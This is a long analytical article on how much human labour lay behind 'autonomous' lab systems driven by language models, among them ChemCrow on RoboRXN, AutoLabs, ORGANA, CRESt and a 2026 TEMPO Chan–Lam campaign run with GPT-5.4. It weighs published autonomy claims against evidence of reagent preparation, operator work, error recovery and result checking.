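The repair loop probably made these changes. Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical validation errors, and 0.2 ml would barely wet the bottom of a 100 ml reactor. The supplement doesn't explain the difference, so a person could also have edited the procedure.

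Either way, the changes affect the chemistry. Two dissolved substances react more slowly when they are more dilute, and the stirring time did not increase to compensate. Without purification, the run produced a solution containing the catalyst and whatever else was in the reactor. A procedure counts as valid if the robot can carry it out, even if it doesn't give a good yield of a usable product.

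### How the products were identified

The robot syntheses ended with analysis by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry (HPLC-MS). For each compound, the researchers report one expected mass and one measured mass, such as 192 and 192.14 for DEET. They report no yield, purity, comparison with an authentic sample or repeat synthesis for any of the four compounds.

The identifications are very probably right, because the reactions are well known and the starting materials leave few other possibilities. The evidence for them is still weaker than in the Coscientist paper, which included measurements of pure standards. It also doesn't show how well the syntheses worked.

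In the DEET procedure, for example, the reaction releases hydrogen chloride, and the amine is the only listed ingredient that can absorb it. An amine molecule that absorbs hydrogen chloride stops reacting, so the 4.1 millimoles of amine could produce at most about 2 millimoles of DEET, or 64% of what the 3.2 millimoles of acid chloride could otherwise give. The expected mass would appear in the spectrum even at a 6% yield, so its presence doesn't show how much DEET was made.

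Chemists use Takemoto's catalyst to make one mirror-image form of a product in preference to the other, which requires the catalyst itself to be in a single mirror-image form. The researchers describe the starting amine only as "trans", which covers both forms. They may well have used the correct one and shortened the name, but a mass measurement cannot distinguish the two forms.

Bran and colleagues do not say who compared the masses. As the agent received only the launch message, a person probably did.

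### What RoboRXN's operators do

IBM Research's *RoboRXN* describes the platform as designing and making molecules "with as little human intervention as possible". Chemistry World reported on a live demonstration in August 2020 in which the robot made a candidate COVID-19 drug molecule within an hour. Wendy Warr, a consultant on chemical software, told the magazine that the platform would probably still need a lot of manual work to prepare materials and set up the robots.

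A later project on the platform shows this work much more clearly. *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes* (Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the best conditions for attaching iodine to four alkynes. Its first author, Oliver Schilter, also co-wrote the ChemCrow paper. Atinary's optimisation software chose the conditions from 12,036 permitted combinations, and RoboRXN ran the reactions.

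For each reaction, the software gave an operator the mass or volume of each reactant to load. The operator added salts and other solids to the steel reactor by hand. In one example in the supplement, Schilter and colleagues describe someone mixing 1.16 grams of alkyne with 10 ml of acetonitrile to make the alkyne solution. Once the sealed reactor was in the platform, the operator started the run from a web page.

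The robot did the rest of the bench work. It flushed the reactor with nitrogen, added the liquids with a syringe pump, and rinsed the needle between additions. After two hours of stirring at the chosen temperature, it stopped the reaction and added an internal standard. It then diluted and filtered a sample and injected it into the chromatograph.

The operator then checked the chromatogram, picked out the relevant peaks and typed their areas into the web page. A program calculated the yield and sent it to the optimiser, which chose the next conditions. The three optimisation campaigns had 49 experiments in total, and people had to load and read each one. Schilter and colleagues call this "autonomous optimization". The choice of conditions was autonomous, but the cycle needed a person at two points in every reaction.

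The manual preparation may also have affected the results. The highest reported yield is 155%, which is impossible. Schilter and colleagues attribute this to a slight offset in their calibration curve, which they suggest came from accumulated errors from sources such as handmade mixtures, sample injection and evaporating stock solutions. An agent that received only the yields would have to recognise that some were wrong.

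The ChemCrow runs probably needed similar work, because they used the same kind of 100 ml steel reactor and the same sequence of sampling, dilution and filtration. But ChemCrow's execution tool launched the run itself after the user agreed, so an operator may not have had to press a start button. Someone still had to load the reactor first.

### The new chromophore

For the chromophore, the user asked ChemCrow for a molecule that absorbs light most strongly at 369 nanometres, just outside the visible range. The user also told it to load a dataset, clean it, train a model and use the model to choose from a list of candidates. According to the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the dataset contained 20,247 combinations of chromophores and solvents. ChemCrow trained a random forest, a standard model that averages many decision trees. The model's typical error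 was 37 nanometres.

The list had only 35 candidates. A program had applied 50 reaction rules to chemicals available at the robotic facility to produce a set of possible molecules. Filters then removed any that appeared in patents or in the database PubChem, and any that RXN for Chemistry could not trace back to substances in the laboratory. Bran and colleagues do not make clear whether the agent or the researchers ran these filters. In the main text, they describe the agent as helping to screen a library, which suggests that the researchers supplied it. If so, the researchers had already limited the list to new molecules that could be made, and the agent's contribution was to pick one of the 35.

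The chosen molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target. The researchers call this approximately the desired property. The difference is within the model's typical error, so the model worked about as well as expected, but it is less clear that the model helped. The three most similar molecules in the training data absorb at 347, 351 and 415 nanometres, and the first two are closer to the target than the new molecule is. Bran and colleagues report no measurements for the other 34 candidates, so readers cannot tell whether a random pick would have done worse.

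The synthesis took two steps, both using palladium catalysts. The first was a Suzuki coupling, one of the two reactions in the Coscientist experiments. After each step, someone extracted the product with solvent, dried the solution and purified the product by silica column chromatography. The procedure uses round-bottom flasks throughout, with no mention of a robot.

The researchers write that the molecule "was subsequently synthesized and analysed" but do not say who did it. The equipment indicates that a person made it by hand, most likely a chemist at IBM. The starting materials came from IBM's facility. The product was identified partly with an 80 MHz nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, a type that Schilter and colleagues also used for reference compounds they made in glass flasks. This evidence is circumstantial, since other laboratories have such instruments too.

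The human chemist did more of the work on this product than on the four robot-made compounds, and the product is also better characterised. The researchers purified it and report its resonance spectra as well as its mass, although they again give no yield.

| Stage | Four RoboRXN syntheses | Chromophore |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | User set the goal and approved the launch; agent chose at least some of the compounds; IBM's models chose reactants and conditions | User set the target and the steps of the analysis; agent trained the model and picked one of 35 candidates; final choice of reaction conditions not reported |
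| Reagent preparation | Not reported; almost certainly people, before the launch | Almost certainly a person, after the agent's suggestion |
| Instrument setup | Not reported; on this platform, operators load the reactors | Almost certainly a person, after the agent's suggestion |
| Error recovery | Agent's software repaired invalid instructions before the launch; physical faults not reported | Not reported |
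| Result checking | Robot probably took and injected the samples; a person probably compared the masses, after the run | Almost certainly a person, after the synthesis |

### "Removing the need for human intervention"

In the journal version, Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow adapts a procedure until it is valid, "thereby removing the need for human intervention". This claim applies only to validation, where a chemist would normally have to correct invalid actions before the robot could start. ChemCrow's repair loop corrects them automatically. The claim is believable, and the extra solvent in the Takemoto procedure fits it, but the researchers do not report how many rounds of repair the procedures needed or whether the loop ever failed.

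Three statements the researchers make elsewhere indicate that the sentence describes only part of the experiment.

The journal version adds that a person with access could have used the tools individually, "with likely the same result". According to PyPI's *Python wrapper for IBM RXN for Chemistry*, IBM's software package lets a user predict a route, turn it into a synthesis and start it on the robot or a simulator. The agent therefore saved someone from having to learn and operate the software and fix the validation errors. A chemist with the same tools could probably have made every compound it made. The added statement limits how much of the success can be credited to the language model, but it does not imply that humans did more work than reported.

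In their discussion of safety, Bran and colleagues write that any automated chemical platform has "a heavy level of review and control by human operators and chemist experts". They don't describe any such review for the four syntheses, but it probably took place, given that IBM allowed only limited access to the platform. If so, experts could have stopped or corrected a bad plan, and the word "autonomously" leaves out an important part of the process. Otherwise, the reassurance about safety doesn't apply to the paper's own experiments.

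The third is the description of a tool called "Human", which lets the agent ask the user a question when it is unsure what to do next. The researchers also used it to make the agent ask permission for certain actions. Having such a tool is sensible and does not mean that the agent used it for advice. But a user who told the agent which reagent to choose would be making part of the decision, which would weaken a claim of autonomy far more than approving a launch request would. The main text does not include a count of either kind of question for the four syntheses.

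Despite these statements, the abstract of the journal version still says the agent "autonomously planned and executed" the four syntheses. In *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*, the ETH Board, which oversees EPFL, also wrote that ChemCrow could plan and execute syntheses autonomously, and mentioned neither the permission step nor the operators. Boiko and colleagues, by contrast, added "(semi-)autonomous" to their abstract.

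Outsiders can check part of the work because the researchers released records of their experiments and an open-source version of ChemCrow. That version had 12 of the tools when the preprint appeared. RoboRXN is proprietary, so few people could repeat the syntheses in the same way.

### Experts, an automatic grader and repeated runs

Bran and colleagues also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools, on 14 written tasks such as planning a synthesis or explaining a reaction. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. To hide which system had written each answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's answers in a more ordinary style. A separate instance of GPT-4 graded the answers too.

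The experts preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 overall, especially on the harder tasks. They rated ChemCrow's chemistry as more accurate and its answers as more complete, but found the two about equal in reasoning. The GPT-4 grader scored GPT-4 higher. The researchers found that the grader gave high scores to fluent answers that looked complete, and concluded that it could not replace expert assessment where facts matter.

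The answers on Takemoto's catalyst show how large the disagreement could be. ChemCrow proposed the one-step route that the robot used. GPT-4's six-step route included unnecessary protecting groups and would not have produced the catalyst. The grader gave GPT-4 the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". The example also shows what the planning tools contributed, since GPT-4 did not find a workable route without them.

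These tests involved no laboratory work, but they help show whether a language model could replace the person who checks an experiment's results. GPT-4 would have been a poor choice for that job in 2023. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result does not show what a current model could do.

The researchers tested ChemCrow's consistency by giving it one of the tasks five times. It had to predict the products of adding hydrogen to 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, using two different catalysts. With a Lindlar catalyst, the reaction stops at a double bond and produces an alkene, while with ordinary palladium it continues to a single bond and produces an alkane. The prediction tool returned the correct structures every time, but in two of the five runs the agent misread the alkane as a "trans-alkene" and then gave a wrong explanation of how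 the catalysts differ.

The researchers' count is generous, because all five answers contained an error and the researchers point out only the two more serious ones. In all five runs, the agent called the first product a "cis-alkene". The terms cis and trans describe which sides of a double bond the attached groups are on, and they do not apply here because the double bond is at the end of a chain.

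In these runs the tool's output was correct, but the agent misinterpreted it. Giving ChemCrow access to the HPLC-MS data would therefore not have been enough to automate the checking of its syntheses. Someone would also have had to test how often it read such data correctly, which neither the written tasks nor the four syntheses measured. *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which presents an extended version of ChemCrow, likewise describes the evaluations of ChemCrow and Coscientist as narrow in scope.

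## Later university systems and repeated tests

The physical syntheses by Coscientist and ChemCrow were demonstrations, and the main texts of the papers don't report how many attempts failed. One success is compatible with almost any success rate, since even a system that works 5% of the time succeeds about once in 20 attempts. Ten successes in ten attempts are far more informative, because a system with a success rate below 74% would achieve that less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

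Laboratories seldom repeat a whole experiment that often. According to *ChemWorld* (2026), sample supply, instrument access and the wait for results all limit exact repetition. Repeating only the language model's part is much easier. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, describes an experiment at the University of Liverpool and lists 20 repeats each for batches 1 and 24 to test how much the outcome varies by chance. The AutoLabs project ran similar tests with robot instructions on a larger scale.

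### Earlier systems with physical runs

ORGANA is a robotic assistant from the University of Toronto. *Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chemist explains an experiment in speech or text and a language model turns the explanation into goals. Conventional planning software then works out the movements of the robot arm and the other equipment. The system locates the glassware with cameras, but the chemist has to tell it what each beaker is for.

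In the most advanced experiment, ORGANA measured how the electrochemical behaviour of a quinone, a type of molecule used in some batteries, changes with acidity. It polished the electrode, made up the test solutions with a pump, took the measurements and proposed the next buffer (a solution that holds the acidity steady). The researchers had adjusted the buffers by hand. ORGANA's data gave an acidity constant of 8.03, compared with 8.02 from chemists who did the experiment by hand. The literature value is 7.68.

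Darvish and colleagues ran few complete experiments. They list two solubility runs, one recrystallisation and one acidity test. They report three complete electrochemistry experiments in one passage and two in another.

The researchers tested ORGANA's error detection more often. In 40 trials with normal results, it raised three false alarms, and in eight trials with deliberate errors, it missed one. The deliberate errors were nonsensical observations, so these trials tested whether the software noticed a strange result. The user still had to correct the cause, and the planning software could not revise its plan during a run. Users needed about four minutes to give spoken instructions or seven to type them, compared with more than 30 minutes for the manual experiment. These times apparently leave out the researchers' work on the buffers and the robot.

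LLM-RDF, a 2024 system built on GPT-4, divided reaction development among six agents, which searched the literature, designed experiments, ran hardware, read spectra, advised on separation and interpreted results. Chemists worked with the agents through a web application while developing a copper-catalysed oxidation. The agents did more of the result checking than ChemCrow, but none was assigned to prepare reagents or repair equipment.

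MIT's CRESt (2025) combined a model that handles text and images, a statistical method for choosing experiments, and robots that made and tested materials. MIT News reported that the researchers used it to explore more than 900 chemistries and run 3,500 electrochemical tests, and that they found a fuel-cell catalyst with record power density. The robots evidently did a lot of physical work, but the number of tests doesn't show how often people stepped in. The researchers' feedback also helped design new experiments. *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* (Winn, 2025) describes a chat window in which researchers could ask for recipes or tell the system to start preparing samples. Ju Li, one of the developers, called CRESt an assistant and said that human researchers were still indispensable.

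| Stage | ORGANA | LLM-RDF | CRESt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chemist set the goal and procedure; software proposed the next buffer | Chemists made requests; agents searched the literature and designed experiments | Researchers made requests and gave feedback; software proposed recipes |
| Reagent preparation | People adjusted the buffers; a pump made the test solutions | Probably people | Robots made the materials; people probably supplied the starting chemicals |
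| Instrument setup | User identified the beakers; people probably put them in place | An agent controlled the hardware; people probably loaded it | Probably people |
| Error recovery | Software flagged strange results; user corrected the cause | Probably people | Probably people |
| Result checking | Software analysed the data and wrote a report for the user | Agents read the spectra and interpreted the results for the chemists | Robots tested the materials; software analysed images on request |

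Some newer robots take over steps that these systems left to people. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a platform that weighs solids, carries out titrations, and runs continuously for up to eight hours without human intervention. Eight hours is the length of the longest run and does not show how often runs of that length succeed.

### AutoLabs: from a request to robot instructions

AutoLabs, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns a plain-English description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a large liquid handler made by Unchained Labs (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2026). The user chooses the compounds and most of the amounts and conditions, and the system calculates volumes, assigns chemicals to vials and puts the steps in order. Without AutoLabs, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks translating an experiment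 into robot instructions, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

A supervisor agent passes tasks to five other agents, which clarify the request, do the calculations, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and format the procedure. Panapitiya told R&D World that the team had started with a single agent, which tended to lose track of its instructions in long conversations. A conventional program does most of the conversion of the finished procedure into the robot's file format, because the researchers found this more reliable than having a language model write the file.

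The researchers tested AutoLabs on five experiments. The easiest was making eight solutions of naphthalene in methanol, and the hardest was synthesizing esters on two plates with six reaction times. They compared 20 configurations of the system, which varied in whether they used one agent or several, whether they had calculation tools, how they checked their own work, and which language models they used. Each configuration attempted each experiment ten times, for a total of 1,000 procedures.

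Nobody helped the agents in these tests. Whenever an agent asked a question, a program replied, "Please use your best judgment and proceed."

### How the researchers scored the procedures

For each experiment, the researchers wrote a correct procedure by hand as a reference. A generated step matched a reference step if it had the same action on the same plate and nearly the same chemical or setting name. From the matches they calculated three numbers:

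- precision = matching steps ÷ generated steps
- recall = matching steps ÷ reference steps
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The reference for the third experiment has 17 steps. If an agent wrote 20 steps and 15 of them matched, the precision would be 0.75, the recall 0.88 and the F1 score 0.81.

F1 ignores amounts, so a step that adds 5 milligrams instead of 50 still counts as a match. The researchers therefore also compared the amount of every chemical in every vial:

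error = √(average of (generated amount − reference amount)²) ÷ (largest reference amount − smallest reference amount)

An error of 0.03 could mean that the amounts were typically wrong by 3% of the range, or that one amount was badly wrong. If one of 200 amounts is wrong by 42% of the range and the rest are exact, the score is the same as if all 200 were wrong by 3%.

Averaged over the five experiments, the best configurations reached an F1 of about 0.87 and an error of about 0.03. The reference procedures average 14 steps. For a generated procedure of that length, an F1 of 0.87 means about two steps are missing and two are extra or wrong.

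Some of these mismatches were harmless. Agents often added water in several portions instead of one, which lowered the F1 score even when the vial ended up with the right contents. In the third experiment, they added the water and ammonia last. These came first in the reference procedure, but the researchers judged both orders valid. But a missing heating step lowers F1 no more than a missing step that hardly matters. The averages therefore don't show how many of the 1,000 procedures a chemist could have run unchanged, which would be the most useful success rate.

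The choice of language model made the largest difference. Using o3-mini throughout instead of GPT-4o reduced errors in the amounts by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several. o3-mini is trained to work through a problem before answering. In the second experiment, the request specified a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, but GPT-4o treated it as pure. A robot following those instructions would have added about a hundredth of the intended amount. OpenAI had released both models by early 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

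### What the self-checks caught and missed

AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. In the guided check, a language model goes through seven criteria, such as units, delays and plate formats, one at a time. In the unguided check, o3-mini looks for any mistake in the whole procedure and can revise it up to five times.

The guided checks mainly improved the steps. The unguided checks reduced errors in the amounts by 37% for the single agent with GPT-4o and by more than half for the other types of agent. Part of this improvement probably came from using a stronger model to check the work. The unguided checks also introduced more unnecessary additions of water.

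Neither kind eliminated the common errors, which included miscalculated volumes, inconsistent units and omitted heating, stirring or capping steps. Panapitiya told R&D World that the process can repeat until "the system is confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors". That confidence is weak evidence that the protocol is correct, because the checking model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the procedure.

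Many omissions came from gaps in the request. When it did not mention cooling the plate to 25 °C at the end, about half of the procedures lacked that step. The request in the fourth experiment did mention it, and the step was almost never missing. The researchers had deliberately left out some settings, and the automatic reply gave the agents no way to learn them, though a person could supply them in normal use. Giving the agents validated procedures from three similar experiments helped one configuration but made another worse.

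### Human review

AutoLabs requires a person to verify the instructions before the robot runs them. Panapitiya and colleagues explain that the robot's constraints are mostly written into the agents' prompts in ordinary language, which does not guarantee that the agents obey them. Users also choose hardware options for each step, such as pipette tip size, with recommendations from the software.

The researchers tested two kinds of human help. In one, three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the agents' questions but did not volunteer corrections. On the easy and moderately difficult experiments, the procedures the system produced with their help were less accurate than those it produced alone. The researchers suggest that unclear answers misled the agents, which is plausible. Three users are too few to show how non-experts generally do.

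A systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well could correct anything, and the corrections improved the scores in most of the experiments. The engineer had the system add a solid before the liquids and account for the density of the chemicals. In the fifth experiment, they asked it to remove a delay that made the reaction timers useless.

The engineer also missed several errors. AutoLabs left out stirring commands in the third experiment and assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates in the fourth. In the fifth, it set a stirring speed of zero and added an unnecessary delay. So an expert's approval is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that a procedure is correct. The researchers don't name the engineer, who may have been Heather Job, an author who programs and operates Big Kahuna. If so, the expert was evaluating the team's own system.

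### From a valid file to a physical run

The researchers next checked whether the robot's software accepted the instructions. They report that the final version of AutoLabs had a 100% loading success rate for the first four experiments and "occasional issues" for the fifth. They do not state how many files they loaded, so the precision of the 100% figure is unknown. All the procedures made with the engineer's help loaded, and all five experiments ran in a simulation mode in which the robot's arms do not move.

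| Experiment | Task | Steps in the reference | Loading success | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight naphthalene solutions | 6 | 100% | Physical run |
| 2 | Battery electrolytes with three salts | 11 | 100% | Physical run |
| 3 | Imine synthesis on one plate | 17 | 100% | Simulation |
| 4 | Ester synthesis with samples diluted on a second plate | 21 | 100% | Simulation |
| 5 | Ester synthesis with six reaction times | 15 | Occasional issues | Simulation |

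Only the first two experiments ran on the physical robot, and Panapitiya and colleagues do not explain why. They may have lacked time or materials. Those two experiments only involve making mixtures, while the other three are syntheses, so AutoLabs has not been shown to carry out a chemical reaction. The main text reports no measurements of the solutions from the two physical runs, so "successfully" apparently means that the robot finished its steps.

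The engineer's procedures for the last three experiments loaded and ran in simulation but still contained errors. As with ChemCrow's validated procedures, passing these checks did not guarantee that a procedure was correct.

For an experiment to succeed without help, several things have to go right:

P(success) = P(correct instructions) × P(no unrecovered fault, given correct instructions) × P(correct reading of the result, given both)

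If the three probabilities were 95%, 80% and 90%, for example, the experiment would succeed 68% of the time. Repeated tests like those of AutoLabs provide evidence about the first probability. They allow fair comparisons between designs and can reveal errors that a single demonstration would probably miss. They provide almost no evidence about the second probability, which depends on dissolved reagents, clean needles and the people who stock and repair the robot. Robot faults are especially important in long runs. Even a perfect score on all 1,000 procedures would not show that Big Kahuna could do the chemistry unattended.

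The laboratory's public description was more favorable than the paper. PNNL reported, citing Panapitiya, that AutoLabs translated the descriptions successfully "in every instance", and did not mention the problems with the fifth experiment. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) claimed "near-expert procedural accuracy" in the preprint, but wrote more cautiously in the journal version that AutoLabs "approaches expert-authored reference procedures on the benchmark".

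*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes AutoLabs as part of a shift from asking whether a language model can operate a robot to asking whether a system can catch errors before they reach the experiment. Measuring how well a system catches errors requires repeated tests, which many papers still don't include.

### Language models that write instrument-control code

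In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) used ChatGPT to write software for a motorised stage and an instrument that applies a voltage and measures the current. The work was in optoelectronics, but chemistry laboratories need the same kind of software.

The researchers assembled and connected the hardware, found out how each device communicated and gave ChatGPT information from the manufacturer's documentation. They asked it to write the code in small steps and wait after each one until they had confirmed that it worked. The finished program moved a sample in a zigzag and built an image from the measured current.

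They then built an agent that worked without these confirmations. It wrote code, ran it on the measuring instrument and used the output or error messages to revise it, much as Coscientist had corrected its heater-shaker code. A person had specified the task and the first step, which was to list the connected devices. The agent eventually measured how the current through a light-sensitive resistor changed with voltage.

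This shows that a language model can replace some of the programming in the setup stage. Xie and colleagues call the agent's performance reliable, but their main text reports one completed measurement and no success rate. They recommend testing such code in an isolated environment under human supervision.

### An agent that chose measurements

In the oxidant screen of Liu and colleagues, the agent mainly checked results, the final stage of the experiment. The researchers were looking for the best way to join two molecules of *p*-toluidine into a dye. The plate's 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

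The agent proposed the screen based on the oxidants in the laboratory, and chemists reviewed the design. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues write that humans designed the plate, so the chemists may have done more than review it. People then pipetted every well by hand. After 16 hours, they stopped the reactions, added an internal standard and filtered each mixture by hand into a new plate.

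Once the plate was in the LC-MS instrument and the campaign was approved, the agent chose the order of the measurements and interpreted the results. The longest it went without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

| Stage | AutoLabs, two physical runs | Oxidant screen |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People set the chemistry and had to verify the instructions; agents calculated volumes and ordered the steps | Agent proposed the screen; chemists reviewed it and a researcher approved the limits |
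| Reagent preparation | Almost certainly people; main text does not name them | People, by hand |
| Instrument setup | User chose hardware options; main text does not say who loaded the robot | People prepared the plate and loaded the instrument |
| Error recovery | Agents and users corrected instructions; physical faults not reported | Agent flagged failed wells and ordered repeat measurements |
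| Result checking | No measurement of the solutions reported | Agent ranked the oxidants; people checked the product's identity and the ranking |

Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Its best well reached about 30% of the theoretical yield, and the best wells of the next three oxidant systems produced only 7–8% as much. To check the ranking, the researchers measured the peaks again with the instrument manufacturer's software, which gave the same best well and also put permanganate far ahead. The next three were too close to rank by either method. Remeasuring the peaks was a good check of the agent's analysis but not of the chemistry, because both methods used the same traces and each condition had only one well.

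The agent also flagged two wells, B2 and C4, as possible failed sample transfers. Neither contained a measurable amount of the internal standard that people had added before filtering. Measuring B2 again did not help, which suggests that the fault was in the plate rather than the injection. The agent had probably detected a mistake in the manual work but could not fix it. Neither well had usable data by the end of the campaign, and a person would probably have had to filter the mixture again or repeat the reaction to get any.

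## Human work in the industrial campaigns of 2026

People gave Coscientist, ChemCrow and AutoLabs their research goals. In two campaigns in 2026, language models also proposed what to study. Both used the laboratory of Molecule.one, a Polish company. The first, with OpenAI, ran from March to June, and the second, with Google, from October to November. The companies call both campaigns "near-autonomous".

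Molecule.one's platform, Maria, combines chemistry models, a collection of reaction data and an automated laboratory near Warsaw. In XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist*, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, describes AI as the laboratory's primary operator, with humans in a supporting role. The laboratory opened in 2022 to produce data for AI models. According to Molecule.one (2025), by October 2025 it had been running 12,000 very small reactions a week for a month.

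### How the model arrived at TEMPO

The first campaign concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join the carbon fragment of a boronic acid to another atom, often nitrogen. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which are common in drug research, because their nitrogen reacts weakly and the boronic acid tends to decompose first. The copper needs an oxidant to reactivate it after each coupling, usually oxygen from the air. The campaign's main finding was that adding TEMPO, a mild and stable oxidant, raises the yield.

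According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals using prompts that scientists had written. Chemists reviewed only the small group ranked highest and chose four for the laboratory, so the model itself discarded nearly all the proposals. OpenAI does not say how many the chemists reviewed, and choosing four out of six would have mattered much less than choosing four out of 200.

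OpenAI reports that experiments supported three of the four proposals, including the one on TEMPO, and disproved the fourth. But Byrski told XYZ that one of the three still needed a few more data points.

In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026), Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, describes how the TEMPO proposal developed. The work had three phases. After each one, chemists read the model's best proposals and wrote "steering prompts" for further work. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* shows where the chemists gave some of this advice.

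In the first phase, the model started with environmentally friendlier solvents for ordinary amines, then considered boric acid as an additive, and later switched to primary sulfonamides. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.4 identified the sulfonamides "independently", which is fair in that the chemists had asked only for improvements to Chan–Lam coupling. But the model found the problem in a study by Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), who had already described this coupling as challenging and run 3,904 reactions to find better conditions. Choosing a good problem from the literature is useful scientific work, but it is easier than recognising one that nobody has described.

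By the end of that phase, the model planned to test boric acid together with fluoride. The chemists suggested keeping the same range of starting materials but trying different reaction conditions. In the rewritten trace, TEMPO first appears in the model's plans after this advice.

The advice was an intervention in the planning, and probably an important one, because without it the laboratory might have tested boric acid and fluoride instead. It revealed much less than the hint in Coscientist's colour task, because the chemists did not know the answer and, judging by OpenAI's one-sentence description, did not mention oxidants. The published document is a rewritten summary that omits the steering prompts, so readers cannot check the exact wording.

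In an early plan, GPT-5.4 included TEMPO in only one of ten sets of conditions, as an "uncertain mechanistic probe". Jastrzębski thinks the model would probably have given it low priority if the laboratory could have run fewer experiments. Byrski told R&D World that GPT-5.4 hypothesized that TEMPO-like oxidants would improve the yield and reduce side products, so the model must have rated TEMPO more highly by the final proposal. GPT-5.4 contributed by including a doubtful idea and then developing it, which the large screen made practical.

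TEMPO had also been used in the reaction before. In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings of Primary Sulfonamides*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that one of the original Chan–Lam studies had tried it, and that it occasionally worked better than oxygen. They found only two later studies that deliberately used it to develop the method and none that used it for sulfonamides, so the model had applied a neglected option to a new class of molecules.

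### Corrections to the plan

After the chemists chose the proposal, the Maria software turned it into detailed experiments, which people then corrected. According to OpenAI, the largest correction was to avoid the solvent DMSO, which the chemists worried could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Such a reaction would have made those oxidants look worse than they were, and TEMPO might have seemed better as a result. The correction therefore protected the main conclusion, although OpenAI describes the human changes as slight.

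The experimental design also changed. An intermediate plan in the rewritten trace called for testing 500 pairs, from 50 boronic acids and 10 sulfonamides, under ten conditions each. The laboratory used 8 boronic acids and 12 sulfonamides, which makes 96 pairs, one for each well of a standard plate. If removing DMSO was the largest human correction, the software presumably produced this redesign.

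Jastrzębski stresses that GPT-5.4 did not choose from a fixed menu of additives or conditions. This differs from Coscientist, which had a single plate of stock solutions. But GPT-5.4 was still planning for a particular laboratory. It took account of dose sizes, the strength of the stock solutions and what the instruments could measure, and it dropped some ideas because they would be awkward to test there. Rzymkowski and colleagues also based the starting conditions on earlier human work by Gandhi and colleagues.

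The first round tested ten oxidants in 53 sets of conditions, and the second tested 52 sets. With 96 pairs in each set, the total was:

(53 × 96) + (52 × 96) = 5,088 + 4,992 = 10,080 reactions

Between the rounds, GPT-5.4 reanalysed the data and proposed what to test next. Coscientist had done this only with stored yields, and ChemCrow had not done it. The second round varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper and tried three related compounds. One of them, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well as TEMPO and costs much less. The redesign was useful, although people still had to approve the experiments.

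### Inside the robotic laboratory

Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* calls the laboratory "dark", which in manufacturing usually means that a facility can run with nobody inside. OpenAI, however, reports that people helped prepare consumables and reagents. Both descriptions could be true if people stocked the laboratory before a run and then left.

The supporting information for the TEMPO paper gives a detailed picture of the physical steps:

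1. The laboratory bought its reagents. Someone or something dissolved them in 4 ml glass vials, which went into storage at −20 °C under an inert gas.
2. An OT-2, the same model of robot that Coscientist used, dosed the liquids, and a second machine dispensed the solid bases, which were coated onto small beads. Both steps took place inside a glovebox filled with argon because the bases absorb moisture from the air.
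3. The plates left the glovebox, received a seal of aluminium foil and spent 18 hours on a heated shaker.
4. After cooling, each well received caffeine as a standard and a chemical that binds copper. The mixtures then went through a filter plate and into an LC-MS instrument.

The document lists machines for dosing, shaking and measuring, but none for making the stock solutions, sealing the plates or carrying them between stations. Machines exist for these jobs, but a person probably made the solutions, and people may well have moved the plates. If each set of conditions filled one plate, there were 105 reaction plates, plus plates for filtering and analysis. The supporting information does not mention blocked filters, failed injections or repairs, though a campaign of this size probably had some.

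The machines did a great deal of work. Each well needed at least four liquids before heating, so the robot made more than 40,000 measured additions. The analysis took three minutes per sample, which adds up to 21 days of continuous measurement if the laboratory used only one instrument.

Human preparation does not grow in proportion to the number of reactions. Each sulfonamide solution in the first round went into 8 × 53 = 424 wells at 2 microlitres per well, a total of less than 1 ml, so one small vial of each was enough for the whole round, not counting any liquid the robot could not reach. A person could have spent a day or two making stock solutions for about 5,000 reactions. The number of human actions per reaction would then be very low, even though no reaction could have started without that person's work.

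Two sulfonamides and one boronic acid ran out before the second round, and the laboratory replaced them with different compounds. Rzymkowski and colleagues do not report who chose the replacements.

The paper has 22 authors, 19 of them from Molecule.one, which has about 30 employees, so a sizeable part of the company contributed. Authorship is a poor measure of hours, however, and several authors probably worked on software or on the choice of proposals. None of the published accounts gives the hours people spent on the campaign, which would be the most direct measure of the human work.

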